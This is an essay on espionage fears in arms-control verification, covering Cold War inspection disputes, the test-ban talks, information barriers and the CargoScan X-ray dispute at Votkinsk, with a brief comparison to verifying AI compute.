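# Espionage fears in arms verification and the use of information barriers, from missile inspections to AI

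## Why can checking an arms agreement give away secrets?

States sometimes agree to limit their weapons, for example by capping their number of missiles or destroying their stocks of poison gas. Verification is how the parties to such an agreement check that the others are keeping it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists three purposes for it: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting a state that keeps its word show that it does. Even an honest state therefore has reason to want checks, because without them rivals may assume it is cheating.

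A state can do part of the checking from outside with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. These are called national technical means, and they need nobody's permission. On-site inspection puts people or instruments inside the other party's territory or facilities. The party being inspected is the host and the party seeking assurance is the inspector, though in most treaties each state is both. UNIDIR describes a rule of reciprocity, under which every party wants to look as deeply as possible into the others' affairs but can expect to do so only if it accepts the same in return. Each government therefore has to write inspection rules that it can accept at its own facilities.

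Inspectors who come to look for one thing also see others. On a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, they might pass the guard posts, the fuel store and any aircraft in the next hangar. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the host can decide where an inspector goes, when she arrives and how long she stays, but cannot control everything she looks at. The host can confiscate her notes, but nobody can show what she remembers. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted.

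Some of this exposure is unavoidable. If a treaty bans a weapon from military bases, the inspectors need to know where the bases are, and their government could use those locations to choose targets. No procedure can hide the locations from the inspectors and still let them check compliance. Other exposure is incidental, as when inspectors see aircraft in the next hangar that they never needed to see. Devices and procedures for protecting secrets can help only with incidental exposure.

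The secrets a host fears losing also vary. It may fear exposing military vulnerabilities, such as where its forces are, how it guards them and how weak they have become. A 1963 paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's study of arms control, attributed Soviet reluctance to this fear, since access to Soviet territory could supply targets for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The host may also fear revealing its weapon designs. In 1964 US officials noted that inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might disclose the characteristics of American warheads and of the aids that help them get past defences. A third concern is trade secrets, which belong to companies and would likely benefit a competitor. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear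 inspectors for industrial espionage against Western reactor technology.

These losses require different kinds of protection. A host can tow its aircraft out of sight for a day, but it cannot as easily hide a warhead's design from an instrument built to measure the warhead.

Early in the Cold War, American intelligence analysts tried to limit what inspectors could learn. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* (1951) recommended that inspectors count weapons and record their types and sizes, but not collect technical specifications or performance data. The scheme would also exclude manufacturing processes, sensitive research and the details of new weapons. The analysts accepted that these limits would leave the United States with less intelligence about the Soviet Union. They also thought that simple counting might favour Washington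 at first, because Moscow already knew far more about the United States than Washington knew about the Soviet Union. But they doubted that inspections could be kept within these limits in practice.

### How much transparency a deal needs, and how much it can bear

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory from this difficulty. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet rivals who arm against each other often end up poorer and in roughly the same position. An agreement to stop would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for the lack of such agreements. A state can make cheating visible by letting the other side's inspectors in, so something must be stopping it from doing that.

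In their model, state B may arm in secret and state A watches. A can respond to arming with weapons of its own, with sanctions or with an attack. B can stay closed, in which case A relies on its own intelligence, or open itself to monitoring. Opening raises the probability *τ* that A detects a secret programme. In each period a secret effort costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. In its simplest form, the condition for B to keep the deal is

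*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *W* is what B could expect once armed, *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses, *S* is the total value the deal creates for both sides compared with its collapse, and *δ*, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating. B loses its share of the deal's benefits if its attempt to arm succeeds, because everyone then knows, and also if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Every term except the transparency, *τ*, depends on the weapons and the politics, so the inequality sets the minimum transparency needed to deter B. That minimum is higher if B could arm quickly or if the new weapon would matter a great deal.

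There is also a maximum level of openness that B will accept, because inspections may improve A's prospects in a conflict by showing A where B is weak. Past that level, A would do better to attack, or to arm itself to exploit those weaknesses, than to keep the agreement. A cannot credibly promise not to use what it has learned, so B refuses to open that far. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, although both sides would gain from one.

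Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If cheating were almost certain to be detected, B would gain no more by breaking the deal than it could have gained without one, and both sides would save the cost of arming while the deal lasted. This assumes that enough access can make detection nearly certain, which is easier to accept for battleships than for weapons that fit in a test tube.

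Invented numbers can show how the two limits interact. Suppose transparency runs from 0 (the inspector learns nothing) to 1 (cheating is certain to be detected), and the host's loss of secrets is measured on the same scale. Suppose also that deterring cheating takes transparency of at least 0.6, that the host can bear a loss of at most 0.4, and that each unit of transparency causes one unit of loss. Transparency of 0.6 would then cause a loss of 0.6, which the host would not accept. At 0.4, the most the host would accept, cheating would still be worthwhile, so the two sides cannot reach a deal.

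An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in secret data and releases only an agreed, non-secret answer. In warhead dismantlement research, for instance, the inspector would see a yes or a no instead of the measurement.

Suppose a barrier halves the loss at every level of transparency. The host, who can tolerate a loss of 0.4, can now accept transparency of up to 0.8, so any level between 0.6 and 0.8 will support a deal. In this example, the barrier has to remove only a third of the loss to make agreement possible. But if the weapon were so dangerous that the inspector needed transparency of 0.9, the loss even with the barrier would be 0.45, and the deal would fail again. The calculation also assumes that the inspector trusts the barrier's answer. If she suspects that the host has rigged the device, the transparency it supplies may fall below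 0.6, and there will be no deal.

The host, in turn, worries that the equipment may collect more than it should. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls the remedy demonstrable control, meaning that the parties can set what a tool collects and show each other that it collects nothing more. But an inspector who explains how a sensor works may reveal how advanced her own country's technology is. An old, familiar instrument can therefore be easier to agree on than a better new one.

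Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the conflict. Better satellites reduce the need for inspectors. More open societies are easier to watch from outside and have fewer secrets to lose. A neutral third party could inspect and report only whether the host complies, though both sides would have to believe that it was honest and that no rival intelligence service had infiltrated it.

### The evidence from three settings

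Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the great powers between the world wars, on the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003, and on the Cold War superpowers.

The interwar years offer perhaps the clearest case, because the same governments agreed to limit one kind of weapon but failed to agree on others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. Shipyards took several years to build them, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspection could have dealt with this, and both Britain and France believed that Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection at home. The Admiralty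 warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had dwindled, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke the next year of the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried about what France, a friendly power, would conclude, because Britain had guaranteed French security against Germany and inspection might show that the guarantee was worth little.

In Iraq, United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons, and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. The same office guarded Saddam's life, and the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had given up its programmes. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched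 the country after the 2003 invasion, did prove it. This shows that proof was technically possible, but the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so its success is little evidence of what a sitting government could have tolerated.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear missiles, for which Washington had demanded extensive inspections. In 1972 they signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I, which relied on satellites. It therefore limited launchers such as silos, which satellites could photograph, and not the missiles themselves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, but only after US officials had dropped their demand for access "anytime, anywhere", partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access in the United States.

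Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and on hawks who rejected any deal they thought a rival could evade. Coe and Vaynman answer that if inspection gave nothing away, governments could grant the hawks all the inspection they asked for. This seems right, although it assumes that the hawks' demands were sincere. A government that wants to keep arming can also use the risk of espionage as an excuse. The British evidence is strong on this point because it comes from internal papers, where ministers had little reason to pretend. Fewer such papers are available for the Soviet side. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending the conflict over secrets caused.

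### Why missile silos are easier than biotechnology

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change between 1964 and 1972. Another explanation is that missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 US analysts reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launching facilities, so a photograph of a rocket on a pad did little to show which programme it belonged to. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos. The two explanations are compatible, since satellite photographs are most useful when what they show could have only one purpose.

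Political scientists call this property distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart. A second property, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. In the illustration above, low distinguishability raises the required 0.6, because the inspector has to look more closely. High integration makes each unit of transparency more damaging to security, because whatever she looks at sits among other secrets.

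Missile silos do well on both counts. They look like nothing in civilian life, and long-range rockets have few uses beyond nuclear strike and space launch. Biotechnology does badly on both. The agents are microscopic, much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons, and the industry extends into medicine and farming. An inspector would have to go deep into a laboratory to learn anything useful, and would find commercial secrets there. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no inspection system. A technology can also have one property without the other. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but they are separate from most of a country's other secrets, and many states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. The classification can change with time. Spacecraft that can dock with a satellite, whether to repair or sabotage it, became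 common only in the 1970s.

In artificial intelligence, compute is the processing power of AI chips, or the number of operations a task uses. Training produces or changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. AI resembles biotechnology in both properties, because the same chips can serve a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and an inspector close enough to tell which one they are serving may also be close to the weights.

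## Was the Soviet fear of inspectors as spies sincere?

Coe and Vaynman's theory assumes that a host who keeps inspectors out fears what they would learn. The Soviet Union is an obvious test case because it accepted no agreement with inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s, and its leaders repeatedly described inspection as espionage. Some Western officials believed this fear was sincere, while others thought Moscow did not want to limit its weapons and was using espionage as a respectable excuse.

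One way to tell whether the fear was sincere is to compare what Soviet leaders refused with what they offered. A government afraid of spies should object most to foreigners near its military secrets, and less to unmanned instruments or to inspectors in places where it has little to hide. If espionage was only an excuse, Soviet leaders should have raised new objections whenever the West reduced the risk of spying.

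### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international body own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security. According to Finkelstein's *Arms inspection* (1962), Washington would give up its bombs only once this control system was working. Baruch also wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to block it, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history.

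The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. Soviet officials later made clear that controls could begin only after the bans were in force. Much of the dispute was therefore about who would go first. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone inspected a Soviet plant, whereas Baruch's would have opened Soviet plants to inspection while the United States still had bombs.

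The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called the Soviet plan "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and said that it obscured the basic issue of inspection. That July, Gromyko told a committee that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported.

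By November the Soviet position had changed, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov. In October a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any control. Molotov then reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals on this point, and suggested adding "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. He had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and nothing in the cables suggests he meant to stop it. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, partly because Stalin believed Truman would not give up his.

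The evidence from 1946 favours the sceptics. Inspectors would have found a Soviet bomb programme, which the agreement was supposed to prevent, so the fear of exposure amounted to an unwillingness to accept the limit.

Soviet proposals became more specific in May 1955. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes an offer of fixed control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where observers would watch for armies massing for a surprise attack. The Soviet government also argued that states did not trust each other enough to open their industry to foreigners, and that nobody could be sure of finding a hidden stock of bombs. The two sides' drafts differed on who would decide where inspectors went. The Western draft let inspectors enter any installation their duties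 required, whereas the Soviet draft confined them to places the agreement specified.

That July, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange military blueprints and allow unlimited reconnaissance flights over each other's territory, a plan that became known as Open Skies. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records the reaction of the Soviet party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as "100 percent negative". He said the flights would not help disarmament and would only confirm what each side's intelligence services already knew in fragments. A week later, Eisenhower told his advisers that Khrushchev had also called the idea impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

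Khrushchev was right about one purpose of Eisenhower's proposal. The study *Open Skies* says it was meant both to reveal what the Soviet military kept secret and to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. CIA analysts had also judged in 1951 that Moscow had a head start in intelligence, so the United States would have gained more from the exchange.

The Soviet Union was, however, willing to accept some inspection. In November 1958 Soviet delegates proposed aerial photography over central Europe, eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States. They also proposed 28 control posts in the Warsaw Pact countries, six of them inside the Soviet Union, with officers from both sides. Clemens and Griffiths point out that these offers came with demands for troop cuts in central Europe and for keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany, which the Soviet Union wanted anyway.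 But Soviet delegates rejected every Western plan to inspect missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons. They seem to have objected much less to foreigners at railway stations than at missile bases.

### How many inspections?

The longest argument over inspectors was about a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out whether a ban could be policed. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account in a CIA journal, explains the methods they agreed on. For explosions in the air, listening posts could pick up the pressure wave or radio signal, and sampling stations could catch the radioactive debris. An underground explosion kept most of its debris buried, and its main trace at a distance was a tremor that might look like an earthquake. The scientists recommended 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about 30 specialists. They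 expected that tremors the posts could not identify might still lead to as many as 100 requests a year to inspect the site.

On such a visit, a team would survey an area that might be several miles across, looking for new mine shafts, tunnels or signs of recent traffic. If suspicion was strong, the team might have to drill hundreds of feet down for radioactive material. The host country could reasonably worry about what else the team might see.

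Soviet scientists were already nervous about equipment. For several weeks they resisted using aircraft to collect debris, although their evidence for relying on ground stations was poor. Scoville attributed this resistance to fear of aerial spying. The Soviet scientists eventually agreed, on condition that only the host country's aircraft would fly over its territory, with foreign observers on board. The most heated meeting of the conference was about using radio techniques to detect high-altitude explosions, and Scoville thought the Soviet side feared these techniques for the same reason. The journal's introduction to his article described the conference's conclusions as "pregnant with latent purport for intelligence", so Western interest was real.

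In January 1959 the United States announced that underground tests in Nevada had shown that earthquakes and explosions were harder to tell apart than the scientists had thought. The estimated number of unidentified earthquakes worldwide each year that were at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion rose from between 20 and 100 to about 1,500, or 300 with better instruments. The United States therefore wanted more posts, more inspections or both. Soviet scientists accused the Americans of misrepresenting the data. Burr and Montford (2003) say in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the new American estimate turned out to be wrong. American officials seem to have believed it at the time, but Moscow understandably suspected that they were looking for reasons to send in more people.

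In April 1959 Khrushchev took up a British suggestion to fix the number of inspections in advance, and his delegate in Geneva offered to drop the demand for a veto if the two sides could agree on a number. They bargained over the number for the next four years. In July 1960 the Soviet delegate offered three inspections a year. The West wanted twenty, based on checking about one in five of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet delegate replied that more than three would be unnecessary and would endanger Soviet security. In 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer of three and said that inspection without general disarmament would amount to espionage.

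Western demands then came down. President Kennedy announced in August 1962 that better seismic research would allow fewer inspections, and his administration came to regard eight to ten a year as enough to deter cheating. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev went back up to two or three. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gave the next Western minimum as seven a year. It also reported that in April 1963 the American and British ambassadors offered Khrushchev a lump sum of inspections spread over seven years. Informed sources believed the figure was 30, or slightly more than four a year. The State Department said the ambassadors had discussed no specific number.

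By then the two sides were only one or two inspections a year apart, if the reported figure was right. On 15 July 1963, Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, met Khrushchev at the Kremlin with a British minister to negotiate a test ban. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev immediately refused even one inspection and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three.

Harriman assured Khrushchev that the United States did not intend to spy. Khrushchev said this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

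The Western numbers reflected Senate politics as well as seismology. A treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where conservative Republicans wanted a system that nobody could cheat. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, had been willing to accept an imperfect one. Kennedy would have considered six inspections a year, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff distrusted the negotiation, and Burr and Montford judge that their opposition in the Senate would have doomed a treaty.

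The chiefs also had their own reason to dislike a ban. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only through "an energetic test program in all environments". The physicist Edward Teller, who also wanted testing to continue, argued that secret underground tests made a full ban unworkable. So some of the Americans who asked for the strictest inspection would have been content to see the talks fail. Khrushchev told the American ambassador in 1962 that he did not think the Pentagon wanted an agreement, and he was probably right about the chiefs.

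### What was there to hide?

That ambassador was Llewellyn Thompson, who saw Khrushchev twice on 25 July 1962, shortly before leaving his post. In telegrams reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson predicted that Khrushchev would accept no more than one or two inspections a year under a test ban, and probably none. He described Khrushchev as "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", but added that Khrushchev probably cared more about concealing "his relative weakness".

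These two motives are easily confused. Hiding the sites protected the missiles from attack, the concern stressed in the 1963 paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. But Khrushchev told Thompson that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans already knew where they were. If he believed that, he had little reason to fear that inspectors would find the bases. They could still have weakened Soviet threats and bargaining power by confirming how few there were.

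The rest of the conversation fits the second motive. Thompson was defending an American plan under which the share of territory open to inspection would match the share of weapons destroyed. A state that cut its weapons by 30% in the first stage would open 30% of its zones. Khrushchev objected, with some reason, that nobody could check a 30% cut without first knowing the total. Thompson answered that inspectors would not need to see all the bases. Years later Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

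This evidence is good but has limits. Thompson was guessing at another man's motives, though he guessed well, and Khrushchev wrote his own account afterwards. The strongest support is what Khrushchev did in July 1963. At the same meeting where he refused to allow even one test-ban inspection, he offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields, ports and major roads in return for Soviet inspectors in the West. When Harriman asked whether the scheme would include missile bases, Khrushchev said no. Four years earlier, the Soviet Union had also agreed to on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no missiles to protect.

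If the fear of spying had been only an excuse, Soviet objections would have been less selective. Sincere fear makes it harder to explain why the number of test-ban inspections Moscow would accept kept changing. A team visiting a remote valley after a tremor would not normally see a missile base, and the host could have insisted on a route that avoided one. Twenty visits a year might have added up to a useful picture of the country, but it is hard to believe that three were safe in July 1960, dangerous in 1961, safe again in December 1962 and intolerable the following July. Khrushchev seems to have changed the number as political conditions changed.

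Finkelstein, writing in 1962 as vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that the Soviet Union found inspection a "convenient vehicle" because the subject was too technical for most newspaper readers. Moscow could win sympathy with a simple call to ban the bomb and leave the West to explain the details. He also suspected that both governments sometimes preferred to quarrel about inspection because a serious discussion of weapons would have revealed what they cared about most. But he did not dismiss the fear, arguing that Soviet military strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, and that the Soviet system of government depended on it too. He expected secrecy to be a problem even in the United States, where inspectors might learn industrial secrets.

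American conduct gave Khrushchev some grounds for suspicion. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep in Soviet airspace, shortly before the leaders were due to discuss the number of inspections at a summit in Paris. Burr and Montford think the incident removed any chance of a deal there. Clemens and Griffiths find that the two sides kept narrowing their differences that summer, and the Soviet offer of three inspections came almost three months after the U-2 fell. So the flight did not make inspectors unacceptable overnight, but it gave Khrushchev an argument that he kept using. Thompson reported that Khrushchev brought up the U-2 many times in 1962 and called the flights "essentially act of war".

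The flights also weakened his case in one respect, because much of what he wanted to hide was already visible from the air. Thompson told him that Soviet secrecy was a "wasting asset", and suggested to Washington that letting Khrushchev know how much American intelligence could see might help the disarmament talks. This was a shrewd idea, because a government has less reason to keep inspectors away from something its rival has already seen.

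American officials did want more from inspection than proof of compliance. Eisenhower spoke in early 1959 of opening Soviet society to "qualified observers", and Burr and Montford say this hope significantly influenced American thinking on inspection. Coe and Vaynman found that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. An American official closely involved in the 1964 missile freeze proposal said the Americans were no more willing than the Russians to accept inspection of their stocks.

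On balance, Soviet leaders seem to have sincerely feared for their missiles, and they had reason to expect that inspectors would collect whatever they could. They also used the fear when it suited them. In 1946 they used it as cover for their decision to build the bomb, and in the test-ban talks they greatly exaggerated the spying risk from a few visits to earthquake sites.

### Black boxes and the 1963 treaty

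One answer to Soviet objections to inspectors was to use instruments instead. In March 1959 an American panel of scientists proposed adding unmanned seismic stations to the network of posts. Each station would record ground tremors and transmit its readings. The panel calculated that, with stations about 170 kilometres apart in the earthquake zones, the network could identify about 98% of events as small as one kiloton. By 1962 negotiators were discussing sealed versions of these stations, which they called black boxes.

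At the 1958 conference, the Soviet side suggested using existing seismic stations to fill gaps in the network, but the West refused because a host could easily falsify the records. A sealed seismometer in the right place would give the inspector data that was harder to tamper with. The host could be fairly confident about what the box would collect, because a seismometer measures ground motion and cannot photograph an airfield or record a conversation. Most secrets were therefore never collected, so they did not need an information barrier to protect them.

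Khrushchev accepted the boxes, and did so again in July 1963 while refusing all inspections. One would expect this from a government worried about human spies, but it would also suit one that wanted to look reasonable while offering something the West would reject, because the two sides disagreed about what a box could prove. Khrushchev held that the boxes made visits unnecessary, while American scientists advised that they still could not identify some tremors without visiting the site. Scoville had explained in 1958 that even a large explosion deep underground could never be positively identified from a distance, because the host could always say it had been an earthquake. More boxes would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but someone would still have to decide what to do about those that remained.

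The negotiators got around this by leaving out underground tests. The treaty signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could watch for violations there from outside, so the treaty required no inspectors or boxes.

Inspection was a real obstacle to a full test ban, but it does not explain why the partial ban took four years. The West offered a partial ban without inspectors in 1959, 1960, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow rejected it each time. In rejecting the 1961 offer, the Soviet government complained that underground tests would continue, though it had resumed its own tests eight days earlier. By the summer of 1963 both sides had run large test series, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

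The partial ban also had a drawback, because the superpowers moved their tests underground, where testing became routine and helped both sides develop new weapons. The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better national means of monitoring the treaty.

Those national means improved quickly, and in the talks that led to SALT I in 1972 the United States accepted satellites in place of the inspections it had demanded. The Soviet Union also had less to lose from limits in 1972 than in 1964, when, as Coe and Vaynman note, a freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. Khrushchev had told Thompson in 1962 that he now worried more about the use of outer space than about aircraft. Ten years later his successors signed limits that American satellites would check. The satellites could not see inside a factory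 or count missiles under a roof, and the Soviet government did not let American inspectors do so until after the 1987 missile treaty.

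## Why did the Soviet Union refuse X-rays at the Votkinsk missile plant in 1990?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A secret factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, the banned Soviet missile that worried Washington most. The treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one missile plant in the other's country, an arrangement called portal monitoring. From the summer of 1988, American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk plant. Soviet inspectors watched the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

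Votkinsk no longer made SS-20s, but it still assembled the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. Each SS-25 left the plant in a closed railcar, inside a sealed tube called a launch canister, and the SS-20 travelled in a canister too. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as head of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, General Roland Lajoie said inspectors had to rule out the possibility that the plant was still assembling SS-20s and shipping them out inside sleeves made to look like SS-25s. He conceded that this was not the most likely way to cheat, since 30 Americans were stationed at the gate.

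Inspectors could not tell from the outside of a canister which missile it held. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) keeps online, a permitted missile could have one stage that outwardly resembled an SS-20 stage, but not two. The SS-25's first stage already did, so the inspectors needed to measure its second. Lajoie said the second stage was within six inches, or about 15 centimetres, of being identical to the SS-20's. The inspectors could have a canister opened eight times a year, but from the front end the third stage largely hid the second.

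The inspectors were examining the SS-25, one of the best Soviet long-range missiles. It was legal, and this treaty did not limit it. Anything the inspectors learned about its design would therefore be the kind of incidental exposure that a host fears.

### How CargoScan worked

The American answer was CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a railcar. The protocol gave inspectors the right to use such equipment, and the two governments signed an agreement on the details on 21 December 1989. FAS's copy of that agreement, the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, specifies the scanning procedure, including the speed of the railcar.

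The plant had to give half an hour's notice before a railcar 14 metres long or more reached the gate, and declare whether the railcar held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. If it did, Soviet staff opened the railcar so that the American inspectors could measure the canister, then closed it. They fixed two markers to the outside of the railcar to show where the X-ray beam should go on and off. They supplied the figures for the height of the X-ray machine's detectors and watched the inspectors set it.

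The inspectors then attached the railcar to a cable, which pulled it past a fixed X-ray source at 15 or 18 centimetres a second, depending on the electricity supply. The beam was about a centimetre wide where it hit the railcar. An inspector switched it on at the first marker and off at the second. At those speeds, it would have been on for roughly twenty seconds.

The X-ray image covered the 307-centimetre cylinder of the second stage, with a margin of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. The memorandum limited it to two strips, one along the missile's top edge and one along the bottom, and excluded everything within 69.5 centimetres of the centre line. The strips included the four points where the motor casing began to curve inwards at its ends, which was enough to work out the stage's length and diameter.

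Each pixel represented 7.2 millimetres along the railcar. If the 15-centimetre difference Lajoie mentioned was in length, it would have covered about twenty pixels, so the two stages would have been easy to tell apart even in this fairly coarse picture.

The inspectors saw the image on a video screen and stored it permanently at the gate. They also made two paper copies, which an inspector and a Soviet escort both signed. The copies went into a monthly report, and each government kept a copy. Because the inspectors saw the measurement itself, CargoScan was not an information barrier, and Soviet secrets were safe only if the machine never photographed them.

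The memorandum gave the Soviet side several ways to make sure the beam stayed within the permitted area. Its staff could put up shielding to protect the rest of the missile and check the beam's power and timing with their own instruments. Before each scan they placed small radiation detectors on the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, and the two sides read them afterwards. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image from the machine's memory while Soviet staff watched, and then scan again.

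The Americans wanted similar protection at home. Under the same memorandum, the Soviet inspectors at Magna got no X-ray machine and could instead look at and measure missile stages above a certain size. Either government could end this arrangement, but before installing an X-ray machine, the Soviet side would have had to show that the machine could not image the parts the two sides had excluded.

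### Three railcars

The X-ray source, the last piece of equipment, was installed in January 1990. American experts tested the machine and declared it ready. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's history, also at FAS, Soviet officials raised concerns in late February about storing data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each concern and argued that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the machine, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

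On 1 March the plant announced that a railcar with a missile was leaving. The inspectors measured the canister and asked to scan it with CargoScan. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet agreed that the system was ready. The two sides moved the car into a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments tried to resolve the dispute.

The car stayed there for eight days. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were taking it away and that more railcars would leave unscanned. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, later wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Americans shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages. The SS-20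 had two, so this appeared to be an SS-25.

Two more missile railcars left later that day, according to the agency's history. A Los Angeles Times report from the time, *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets*, put all three departures on Saturday, 10 March. The inspectors examined the last two cars by hand but did not scan them, so the evidence about their contents was weaker than for the first car.

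Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing how the machine worked with the people who ran the site. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the Soviet side accepted the machine as operational. According to the agency's history, which does not list the changes, CargoScan could still do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March, inspectors were scanning missiles leaving the plant.

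### Which objections were about secrets?

The clearest secrecy concern was how much of the missile the X-ray machine would show. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviets wanted to make sure the machine photographed only what was needed to establish the missile's dimensions. Lifflander also recalled worries about what design details the X-rays might reveal.

The question about tape probably belongs here too, although the agency's history does not give the Soviet reasoning. For ordinary photographs, the two sides had agreed that the host would operate an instant camera and each government would get one print, so the host knew what the inspectors were taking home. Magnetic tape is harder to check because it can hold data that never appeared on a signed paper copy.

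Lifflander says the Soviet side was also wary of what a powerful X-ray might do to the missile's solid fuel. That sounds reasonable for a factory full of rocket motors, but Soviet officials had dropped a technical objection before. They had at first said that inspectors could not have access to an SS-20 because it was too unstable to leave its canister. Later they took one out and separated its stages, and Lajoie's inspectors weighed and measured them.

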